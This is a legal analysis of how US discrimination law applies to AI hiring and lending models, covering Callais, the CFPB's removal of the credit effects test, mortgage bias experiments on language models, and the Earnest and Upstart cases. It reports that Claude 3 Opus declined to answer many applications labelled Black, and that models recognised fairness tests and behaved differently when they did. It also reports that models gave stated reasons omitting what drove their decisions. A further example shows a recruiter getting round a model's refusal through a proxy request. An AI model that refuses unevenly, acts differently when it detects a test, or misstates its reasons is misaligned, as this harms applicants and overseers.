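In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), six Supreme Court justices struck down a congressional map with a second majority-Black district. Louisiana had drawn that district after a federal judge found that its previous map probably violated the Voting Rights Act. The Court decided that the Act had not required the district, so the state had no compelling reason to use race. The majority wrote that, apart from safety in prisons, the only compelling reason the Court had previously accepted was to remedy specific, identified discrimination that had broken the law. It expressly excluded the general effects of discrimination in society, so the contracting cases look like a narrow basis for correcting a model.

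Banks and colleagues apply this reasoning to an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model and either retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate one with a smaller gap. They warn that courts could consider either step discriminatory under *Ricci*, and that the logic of *Callais* would allow it only as a response to intentional discrimination, a condition most disparities in language models would not meet. They present this as a prediction and think the Constitution should not be read that way.

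The prediction is plausible but goes well beyond what the Court decided. *Callais* concerned a state government. The Constitution directly binds state governments and city fire departments, but a private employer answers to Title VII, and *Callais* did not overrule *Ricci*'s passage on test design. The bigger, indirect danger for private employers is that the Court, if it accepted Scalia's argument, could strike down or narrow the law that gives them a reason to correct their models.

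*Callais* could also make it harder for claimants to propose a less discriminatory alternative. It bars challengers from using race to draw a substitute map and requires the map to meet all of the state's legitimate goals. If courts applied that rule to hiring, a claimant could still propose a prompt that ignores employment gaps and then measure its effect by race, but she probably could not propose a model trained on applicants' race to reduce the racial disparity. It is unclear whether her expert could try 5,000 prompts and keep the one with the smallest disparity.

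### What refusals and "ignore race" instructions prove

A model's refusal to exclude applicants by race is mainly evidence about the employer's intent. An employer that chose such a model and told it to ignore race is less likely to have wanted a skewed result. Telling the model to ignore race creates no problem under *Ricci*, because the instruction gives no group an advantage.

The same evidence might limit punitive damages. Title VII allows them only for intentional discrimination committed with malice or reckless indifference to the applicant's rights. An employer could cite its instructions as a sign that it took those rights seriously, though this would be less convincing if it had seen a ratio of 0.73 and done nothing.

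A model's refusal can also hurt the employer. Suppose a recruiter asks the model to remove everyone over 50, and the model declines. The recruiter then asks it to remove everyone who graduated before 1998, and it complies. The employer's logs now contain both requests, which are much better evidence of intent than most claimants find.

None of this is a defence to a claim based on effects. Scalia complained that disparate impact law has no good-faith defence, and an employer that relied on refusals would be raising that defence. An instruction to ignore race may not work, since Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions stopped closing the gaps between groups once the prompts included realistic details about the company. Even if the instruction works, the model can still mark applicants down for employment gaps or for attending a women's college, and the employer would have to show that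 those factors matter for the job.

### Continuing after a bad test

Judge Lin held in *Mobley* that knowledge of an effect is not intent, so keeping a model after a test shows a skew does not by itself prove disparate treatment. The main authority is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), in which a woman challenged a state law that gave veterans, nearly all of them men, priority for civil service jobs. The Supreme Court upheld the law even though legislators must have known its effect. It held that discriminatory intent means choosing a course at least partly because it harms a group, not merely in spite of that harm.

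An employer's knowledge of a skew can still support an inference of intent if the employer had no good reason to keep using the procedure that causes it. The Office of Legal Counsel, which reads disparate impact law very narrowly, accepts that an employer that refuses an equally effective alternative with no downside is more likely to have wanted the disparity. *Callais* contains a similar example. If a state's mapping software produces many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason, the inference of a racial motive is strong.

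Suppose an employer tests ten prompts that pick good candidates equally well. Nine produce ratios above 0.90, but the employer adopts the tenth, which has a ratio of 0.73, and cannot say why. A claimant would have a serious argument for disparate treatment. She could also bring a disparate impact claim, since the employer had refused a less discriminatory alternative. She would first have to obtain the test results, though, and the employer may claim they are privileged, as Workday did.

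### Advertising a tool as "bias-free"

A vendor that advertises its tool as free of bias may also face a deception claim. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate Aon, a large seller of hiring assessments. Aon marketed its assessments as "bias-free" and as having "no adverse impact", according to the ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). A guide for candidates included the claim that there was "no possibility of bias".

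The complaint covers three Aon products. The ACLU alleges that ADEPT-15, a personality test, measures traits that are close proxies for autism, depression and anxiety, and that a video interview tool built on it has the same problem. The third product, gridChallenge, is a cognitive test in the form of a game. According to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge, ADEPT-15 and vidAssess* (2024), Aon's own study of gridChallenge found that all non-White groups scored lower on average than White test-takers, with the largest gap for Black test-takers. An Aon spokesperson told Legal Dive that the company intends its tools to be fair to everyone.

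A deception claim avoids much of what makes disparate impact hard to prove. The FTC would have to show that the advertising was likely to mislead customers about something important to them. It would not have to show that any particular employer rejected people unlawfully, and business necessity would be irrelevant, because a tool can be job related and still have an adverse impact. The gridChallenge study is therefore awkward for Aon but not conclusive, because "adverse impact" normally refers to how many people fail at a given cutoff, and a lower average score does not establish that.

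The ACLU also argues that vendors cause further harm by calling their tools bias-free, because small employers may then not examine the tools and disabled candidates may not realise that they need to ask for a different process.

The ACLU had separately filed charges with the EEOC against Aon and an employer on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant. Law360 reported that the EEOC and the FTC were both investigating, but neither appears to have announced an outcome by early December 2026. The EEOC's 2025 order to close charges based solely on disparate impact may have ended part of the EEOC case, but it did not affect the FTC complaint.

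A language model vendor could truthfully advertise that its product declines requests to exclude applicants by race, if it has tested this. "Bias-free" is a much riskier claim because it implies something about how each employer's applicants will fare, which the vendor usually cannot know before the employer writes its prompt and chooses a cutoff.

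## A mortgage experiment, judged under US federal law

Lenders are subject to different statutes from employers, and in 2026 the federal government stopped interpreting the main credit statute as covering unintended effects. In lending, it therefore matters a great deal whether a model's output depends on an applicant's race or only on facts that correlate with race.

### The experiment of April 2024

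*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 real mortgage applications that US lenders had reported to the government for 2022. The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers made three versions of each application, with scores of 640, 715 and 790. They labelled one copy of each version as coming from a Black applicant and another as coming from a white applicant, for a total of 6,000 applications. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer.

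GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. The interest rates it suggested for Black applicants were 0.35 percentage points higher on average. Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. For a borrower with a credit score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000, the researchers estimated the extra interest at about $35,700 over 30 years.

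The researchers also expressed the gaps in credit score points. An increase of 61 points, one standard deviation, raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points. The racial gap was about twice that, so a Black applicant would have needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. That figure is large partly because GPT-4 Turbo gave credit scores little weight in approval decisions. Scores affected its interest rates much more, and the racial gap in rates was equivalent to about 30 points.

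GPT-4 Turbo approved 91% of the applications overall, which implies approval rates of roughly 95% for white applicants and 87% for Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the model rejected Black applicants nearly three times as often as white applicants.

The researchers repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and five recommended approving fewer of them. Two of the other three approved almost everyone. Averaged across the models, the credit score equivalent was about 52 points for approvals and 24 for interest rates.

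Surface alignment made one model treat applicants less equally. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to nearly every application labelled white, but to only 74% of those labelled Black, even after up to ten attempts. Its responses often stated that lending decisions should not depend on race. When it did give a usable answer, it recommended approval 9.8 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants. If a lender sent unanswered applications to a slower manual queue, this would delay mostly Black applicants.

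When the researchers added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its interest rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling the model to comply with fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

Race still had some effect when the prompt only implied it. Applicants with distinctively Black names had approval rates 1.3 points lower and interest rates 0.10 points higher. Naming the city with the largest Black share of residents in a state, instead of the one with the smallest, raised interest rates by 0.06 points but had no clear effect on approvals. In a separate test that stated applicants' ages, 70-year-olds received interest rates 0.17 points higher than 30-year-olds.

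These gaps might be defensible if they reflected real risk, so the researchers examined 1,000 loans with known credit scores and repayment records. Without information on race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers, but the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.06 points after adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size relative to home value. When the model was told borrowers' race, a gap of 0.43 points remained after the same adjustment, according to slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, but the standard error was about four percentage points, so the true difference could be sizeable in either direction.

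### Tests of newer models

All eight models are now more than two years old. Later tests have mostly found smaller gaps, and some favour minority applicants.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was Black-associated or White-associated. Approval rates and the model's confidence were the same for both groups. Yet the groups still differed in the model's internal numbers, and the researchers could reverse decisions by amplifying that difference. They also had a second model rewrite the prompt repeatedly until Gemma showed a bias against Black-associated names, though the prompt never openly asked for one. An applicant has no legal claim over a hidden association that never affects a decision. But a lender that passes an audit should test again after rewriting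 its prompt or retraining the model.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical decisions. For lending, they combined 12 consumer credit files with 40 names. None of their 36 planned comparisons across the three fields showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing. The test could have missed a small penalty in rankings of loan applicants, so the result is firmer for approvals and ratings.

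The models may also have treated applicants more fairly than they would in real use, because they recognised a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them the purpose of a side-by-side comparison of identical applications, they identified it as a fairness test 89% of the time. They almost never offered that explanation when the applications also differed in quality, as real ones do. A lender should therefore test with realistic applications.

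*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) looked for influences on models' decisions that the models leave out of their stated reasons. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, five of seven models favoured women by roughly two or three percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority applicants by up to six points and QwQ-32B by about two. Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone. The study excluded influences that the models cited, so it does not show that the other models ignored race.

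Writing style is a possible proxy in any application that includes a letter. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) studied complaints about financial companies, not loan applications. Models rewrote each complaint in the styles of people of different ages, education and social status, and three systems then chose a remedy for each version. The share of complaints that received money differed between groups by at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, which is a problem for the individual applicant even if every group fares equally well.

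A lender using a current model is therefore less likely to find the gaps of 2024, at least when the applicant's name is the only indication of race. Tests with names are poor evidence of how the same model would respond if the application stated the applicant's race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) included such a statement and measured both how often each model's interest rate changed and the average change. Lenders should measure both, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

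### The effects test and its removal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers every kind of loan, from mortgages to credit cards. It forbids creditors from discriminating on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers, contains the detailed rules under the Act.

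For almost 50 years the regulation recognised an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. A practice with unequal effects was unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with less unequal effects. The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. This requirement might exclude more women than men, but it would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness at that level of credit.

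A lender would have had trouble passing this test if its model marked down applicants with Black-sounding names, because a name is not evidence of ability to repay and the lender could remove it from the file before running the model. The lender would have had a much better defence if the model relied on debts and credit scores.

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the effects test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate impact. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, according to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July.

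The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel supported the same reading in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), dated 12 June. The office was responding to a question from the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the Act. The Act never mentions disparate impact, so the office did not have to narrow an express provision, as it had in its opinion on Title VII three days earlier.

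### The argument over the text

Both sides start from the Supreme Court's decision in a housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). The Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's state of mind, and that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Court also warned against imposing liability based on statistics alone.

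Title VII forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that the credit statute contains no such phrase. The statute only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected characteristic, which the office reads as describing a deliberate choice.

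The Fair Housing Act also supplies the best textual reply. Its section on mortgage lending, section 805, has no "otherwise" phrase either. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race, which is nearly the credit statute's wording, and the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that section 805 covers disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the Court read section 805 together with the neighbouring section on sales and rentals, which does contain the phrase. That is a reasonable reading of the Court's short passage, but it would give nearly identical words in two lending laws different meanings.

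Defenders of the effects test can also cite the House and Senate reports on the 1976 amendments to the credit statute. In both, the committees wrote that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, using *Griggs* as a guide. The Office of Legal Counsel dismisses the reports as later comments on a law passed in 1974. This objection is weaker for race than for sex, because the original Act covered only sex and marital status, and the reports accompanied the amendments that extended it to race. But the Supreme Court now gives committee reports little weight, and Congress kept the word "discriminate" in 1976 without adding anything about effects.

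According to the Office of Legal Counsel, no federal appeals court had squarely decided whether the Act allows disparate impact claims, although several had assumed that it does. In 2018 the office informally advised the CFPB that the old reading was reasonable. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but *Loper Bright* ended that deference.

### The lawsuits against the rule

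Two fair housing nonprofits and two companies that sell fair lending analysis sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Mayer Brown (2026), they argue that Congress meant the Act to cover disparate impact. They also claim that the CFPB acted arbitrarily and skipped required procedures, and that its acting director was invalidly appointed, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

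The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the final brief is due on 12 January 2027. It says the losing side is likely to appeal and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

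If a court struck down the rule because it found that the statute covers disparate impact, the effects test would return with a clear basis in the statute. If the court struck down the rule only for a procedural fault, the old text would return, but lenders could still argue that the old text exceeded the statute. If the court upheld the CFPB's reading, private claimants would have little chance of winning a disparate impact claim under the Act in that court.

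Until then, a rejected applicant can still sue and ask a judge to interpret the statute independently. The lender would have a further defence, because the Act protects creditors that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. The applicant might answer that the new rule merely declines to prohibit a skewed model, so using one is not "conformity" with the rule. The outcome is uncertain, but this protection makes it riskier to sue over loans decided while the rule is in force.

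### A model that sees the applicant's race

None of these changes legalises disparate treatment. A lender that used GPT-4 Turbo as in the main 2024 experiment would have included each applicant's race in the prompt and then offered Black applicants worse terms. Regulation B separately forbids lenders from considering race when they evaluate creditworthiness, with limited exceptions.

This could happen by accident. Mortgage lenders ask applicants for their race and sex because they must report both to the government. An employee who uploads a complete application file may therefore give the model facts that a human underwriter is not allowed to use.

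The applicant would have unusually good evidence of causation. The Office of Legal Counsel describes a characteristic as the cause of a decision when changing it changes the outcome, and a lawyer could rerun the same file with only the race line altered. Intent would be more contested, because the office requires the characteristic to be a "conscious factor" in the creditor's decision. A lender might say that it uploaded the race field by mistake and never knew that the model used it. That argument would be weak if the lender had designed a prompt with a line for race, and weaker still once the lender had seen test results like those of Bowen and colleagues.

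Telling the model to use no bias would not excuse an interest rate gap that remained. Removing the race field is safer and easier.

Applicants have a harder time challenging proxies under the credit statute. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a lender discriminates intentionally by choosing a neutral factor because it expects that factor to track race. If the model learns the association with race from its training text and the lender doesn't know, nobody has made that choice, so on the government's current reading the applicant has no claim under the Act, however large the racial gap in outcomes.

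A lender that learns of the problem faces greater legal risk. If it kept showing the model applicants' names, knowing that the model penalised names associated with Black people and having no business reason to include them, a court could infer that it intended the result.

| What changes the model's decision | Credit statute, as the government reads it | Fair Housing Act, for home loans |
|---|---|---|
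| A line stating race | Disparate treatment, if the applicant proves intent | The same |
| A name, without the lender's knowledge | Probably no claim | Possible disparate impact claim |
| Debt or credit score | No claim unless chosen as a proxy | Possible disparate impact claim, but the lender may justify it |
| A line stating age | Disparate treatment, with exceptions for some uses of age | Not covered |

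### The Fair Housing Act

A mortgage applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim under federal law because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages. Someone refused a car loan or credit card cannot use the Act. The Act also does not prohibit age discrimination, so older applicants would probably have no federal claim based on effects alone if a mortgage model disadvantaged them through a proxy such as retirement income.

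*Inclusive Communities* shows how hard such a claim can be to prove. A Dallas nonprofit alleged that a Texas agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it imposed a "robust causality requirement", under which a claimant must identify a policy of the defendant and show that it caused the disparity. When the case returned to the trial court, the nonprofit lost because it had not identified a specific policy responsible for the pattern.

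A lender's decision to rank or price every application with the same model looks much more like a policy than the Texas agency's series of discretionary choices did. If swapping the applicant's name changes the rate, that result can also help prove causation, as it can in hiring.

Causation would be harder to prove for a race-blind model like the one in the repayment test. It suggested rates 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers, but credit score, debt and loan size explained most of the gap. The lender could argue that unequal finances caused the gap. An applicant could reply, as in *Griggs*, that the lender's policy turned those financial differences into higher prices. Even if a court accepted that reply, the lender could defend its use of credit scores as a measure of risk.

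A lender would have more trouble defending the language model itself. In the same test, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates predicted late payment, but they added no significant predictive power once the researchers controlled for credit score. The lender would need better evidence from its own loans to show that the model improved on a conventional score.

In 2023 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) restored the 2013 test in its disparate impact regulation. The test follows the same three steps as Title VII and requires the lender to prove that its practice is necessary for a substantial legitimate interest. In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete the regulation and leave the standard to the courts. HUD cannot overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the statute, but without the regulation, claimants would have to rely on court decisions for each side's burden of proof, and lenders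 would have more room to argue for a stricter standard.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The credit statute gives rejected applicants a right to specific reasons. A lender must generally notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either state its reasons or explain how to request them. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the principal reasons, and vague ones, such as failing to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score, are not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The CFPB's summary of its April 2026 rule lists no change to this duty.

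As in the hiring tests, a language model's stated reasons may leave out what changed its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application with identical finances but different religious affiliations. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither answer mentioned religion, so a refusal letter citing debt would have looked proper.

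A lender can violate the statute by giving an inaccurate reason, even without proof of a gap between groups, so the duty to give accurate reasons might cover some conduct that the effects test covered before it was removed. The applicant would still have to discover the inaccuracy, usually by obtaining the model and prompt and rerunning the application.

A lender can make the same check before it sends the letter. If it plans to cite high debt, it can lower the debt figure to an acceptable level and see whether the model approves the loan. It can also reword the application without changing the facts. If the new wording reverses the decision, as it sometimes did in Priest's complaints, debt is at best an incomplete explanation.

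A safer design would use the language model to extract income and debts from documents, and a conventional scorecard to make the decision. The lender could then take the reasons for its decision from the scorecard, after checking that the extracted figures are correct. This design would probably lose little accuracy, since Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models typically perform worse than established credit models on tables of financial data.

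Lenders do not owe a statement of reasons to every applicant harmed by a skewed model. If a lender offers a mortgage on worse terms than the applicant requested and she accepts, Regulation B does not treat the decision as a refusal, so the lender does not have to explain it. Every model in the 2024 experiment suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, and a borrower who accepted such a rate might never learn that a white applicant with the same finances would have paid less.

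## Upstart and Earnest: testing for a fairer lending model

A lender that can justify its model may still lose at the third step of a disparate impact case if the claimant shows that another model would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. The cases of two lenders, Earnest and Upstart, show how such an alternative is found and what the parties then argue about. Neither case centered on a language model or led to a court ruling.

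### Earnest and the default rate of an applicant's college

Earnest makes and refinances student loans. It settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million on 10 July 2025, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* details the allegations, which Earnest denies.

Earnest's first model for refinancing was a scorecard. Its staff chose the inputs and weights they thought would predict default. Until September 2017 one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often former students of a particular college default. An applicant who had always paid on time could therefore score lower because other people who had attended her college had defaulted. The state alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants lost points for this input more often than White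 applicants, and that this affected both approvals and loan terms.

Until June 2023 Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that rejected anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether the person could repay. Until 2018 its staff could overrule the model with no written policy to guide them, for instance by offering a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its earlier decisions.

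According to the state, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and had no firm procedure for checking whether an input predicted default. Its own policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending law, but the compliance officer never received any.

The obvious alternative was to delete the college default rate. If the rate added little to what an applicant's own income and credit history predicted, removing it would have made Earnest's predictions only slightly less accurate. To defend keeping it, Earnest would have needed a study showing that it added a lot.

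Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of its models, their training data and their test results, appoint a team to oversee the models, and report to the attorney general. It may no longer use college default rates, school rankings or the green card rule. The settlement sets no maximum gap between groups and does not mention less discriminatory alternatives, so Earnest must decide for itself when a test result calls for a new model.

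The state relied partly on the federal credit statute, which the federal government no longer reads as covering unintended effects. But the state also alleged that using the college default rate was unfair under Massachusetts consumer protection law, and that theory may survive the federal change.

### Why a fairer model often exists

A less discriminatory alternative is harder to spot when a computer has fitted the model to thousands of past loans. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that one almost always exists. Suppose two models each misjudge 20 of every 100 applicants. Most of the first model's mistakes are rejections of women who would have repaid, while the second model's mistakes fall equally on women and men. Both models are 80% accurate. Computer scientists call this "model multiplicity". A developer who compares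 the models only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the fairer one.

A very accurate model has less room for improvement. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 900 in group A and 800 in group B would repay. A perfect model would approve only those people, for an impact ratio of 0.89. To approve equal numbers from each group, it would have to reject good borrowers from group A or approve bad ones from group B, making at least 100 mistakes among 2,000 applicants, an error rate of 5%. In this example, equal approval rates therefore necessarily reduce accuracy only if the lender's model is already more than 95% accurate.

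Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a general version of this result. They conclude that the result is unlikely to give lenders a sound defence, because the limit matters only at extremely high accuracy. But the proof assumes that someone already knows who will repay, so it shows that a fairer set of decisions exists without showing that a lender could build a model that makes them.

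### How to look for one

Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a fairer and equally useful set of decisions exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. But they show that someone with full information could efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory option. The hardness result is therefore a weak reason for a lender not to look, because the difficulty lies in finding the very best model and the law requires only a better one.

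In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) propose a more exact method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs much as Earnest's scorecard did. The user sets limits on two kinds of mistake, approving people who default and rejecting people who would repay. An optimisation program then searches for weights that narrow the gap between groups without exceeding either limit. In principle, such a program can also prove that no suitable weights exist, which would help a lender accused of not looking hard enough, though the proof would cover only that type of model and that data set. Using real consumer finance data, Gillis and colleagues found that models can produce disparities their users could have avoided.

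A cruder search can also work. Laufer and colleagues retrained models up to 100 times on random samples of the same data, chose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of data, and measured its gap again on a third. When the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the search narrowed the gap by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model. For another type, it narrowed the gap by one point and made the predictions slightly more useful. For a third, it made the predictions less useful. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

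### What the monitor found at Upstart

Upstart's model predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early, and banks and investors use these predictions to approve and price consumer loans. Upstart had grouped colleges by their students' average admissions test scores and used these groups in the model. In 2020 two advocacy organisations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that educational data could disadvantage borrowers of color. Upstart disputed the center's findings but replaced the test scores with graduates' average incomes, adjusted so that colleges with mostly minority students ranked equally on average with the rest. In December 2020 it also agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model. The firm published its main analysis in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) and a final report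 under the same title in 2024.

For approvals, Relman Colfax calculated impact ratios using estimates of applicants' race. It looked for alternatives whenever a gap was statistically significant and the ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's. Impact ratios compare yes-or-no outcomes, so for interest rates the firm instead divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how much rates vary across all applicants. It counted a result above 0.30 as a serious gap. Only the approval rate for Black applicants failed these tests. The firm did not adjust for creditworthiness before running them, because even a legitimate criterion may have a fairer substitute.

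The monitor then trained many versions of the model with different inputs and training settings. It ruled out versions that created a serious new gap for another group or made an existing one significantly worse. It focused on two of the remaining versions, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
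| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The points are units of a confidential error measure that combines default and early repayment. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicted perfectly, but Relman Colfax knew that it predicted too many defaults. Model 2 was about as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished.

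### The disagreement about accuracy

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, but the two never agreed on when an alternative model is accurate enough. Both tested models on several batches of past loans. Suppose the existing model's errors on five batches are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points. They average 500, with a standard error of about 7. An alternative's error is 5 points higher on each batch.

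Upstart would compare the models batch by batch and reject the alternative because it is 5 points worse in every batch. Relman Colfax would accept it because its average of 505 is within 7 points of 500. The monitor reasoned that a company that uses a model knowing its error may vary by 7 points has already accepted that much variation. For Upstart's real model, the standard error was 10 points, so Model 2 was accurate enough and Model 4 was not.

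Upstart has the better statistical argument. A batch of loans that is hard to predict raises both models' errors, so variation between batches does not cast doubt on a consistent difference between the models. The monitor's range also depends on the number of batches. With 15 batches instead of five, the range would have been closer to 5 points and Model 2 would have barely qualified, although its cost to investors would have been the same.

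But Relman Colfax, the monitor, was right that a difference in performance between two models can be real and still not matter. In one test, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to build it but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. Relman Colfax interpreted this result cautiously because it had used some of the later data to choose the model's inputs. It also noted that developers tune their existing model to do well on their chosen measure, so a fairer model will often do slightly worse on it. A lender that insists on equal accuracy may test diligently for years and never adopt a fairer model. In its final report, Relman Colfax warned that such testing could become "window-dressing."

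Upstart replied that investors pay it for the most accurate predictions possible, so it cannot tolerate the losses that some banks accept. It adopted the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a technique called adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. Upstart cited costs and planned to use this technique to reduce disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not verify how well the technique worked.

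### A tenth of a percentage point

Suppose a lender has two versions of a model. With version 1, 4.0% of approved borrowers default, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.72. With version 2, 4.1% default and the ratio is 0.86. For every 10,000 loans, version 2 leads to 410 defaults instead of 400. If both versions approve half of white applicants, version 2 approves 43% of Black applicants instead of 36%, or 70 more of every 1,000 Black applicants.

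If an alternative must be "equally effective", as the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion requires under Title VII, the lender wins as long as the difference in defaults is real. If the law allows the alternative to be slightly less effective, the claimant probably wins, because ten more defaults in 10,000 loans is a small increase for such a large improvement. Relman Colfax would still have kept looking for a fairer model at a ratio of 0.86.

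The result may also depend on who has the burden of proof. If each version had approved 10,000 different borrowers, the standard error of the difference in default rates would be about 0.28 percentage points, so a difference of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance. The data would then not establish whether version 2 is worse or equally good. In most cases the claimant must prove that it is equally good, so this uncertainty would help the lender. For home loans in New Jersey, the lender must prove that no alternative exists, so the same uncertainty would help the claimant.

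Courts have not settled how effective an alternative must be. Relman Colfax found that some courts required it to be equally effective, while others required only that it serve the defendant's legitimate needs. One court defined "equally effective" as comparable, not identical.

The best argument for strict equality is that a small allowance has no obvious stopping point. Once the lender has adopted version 2, another claimant can propose a version with a default rate of 4.2%. A court could address this by looking at how much accuracy loss the lender accepts elsewhere. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders keep using an ageing model until its accuracy score has fallen by more than 5%. Such a lender would struggle to argue that a smaller fall is unacceptable when it narrows a racial gap.

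A default rate also doesn't measure all of a model's costs and benefits. A version of the model that approves more people may have more defaults and still earn more in total. Under Model 2, Upstart would have collected more fees, but its investors would have expected less profit, so a court would first have to decide whose business needs count.

### When fairness measures conflict

Narrowing the gap in approval rates can widen the gap in default rates. In the earlier example, 900 people in group A and 800 in group B would repay. A lender could approve 850 from each group by rejecting 50 good borrowers from group A and approving 50 people from group B who will default. Approval rates would be equal, but about 6% of group B's borrowers would default and none of group A's would. A default can ruin a borrower's credit, so some of the people the lender meant to help would be worse off.

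*Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) warns that reducing unequal outcomes can make a model's predictions less valid for the most vulnerable borrowers. In the paper's simulation of a lender, the two aims could be balanced, with regulators deciding how much weight to give each. Relman Colfax tried to prevent the loss of validity by ruling out any alternative model whose risk predictions were meaningfully less accurate for some groups. But it never checked whether the alternative it favoured met that condition, because Upstart had already updated its model.

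Disparate impact law is mainly concerned with selection rates, so a claimant could propose a version of the model whose extra loans go mostly to people who cannot repay them. The lender would have a good reply if it could show this.

### Should the lender have to search?

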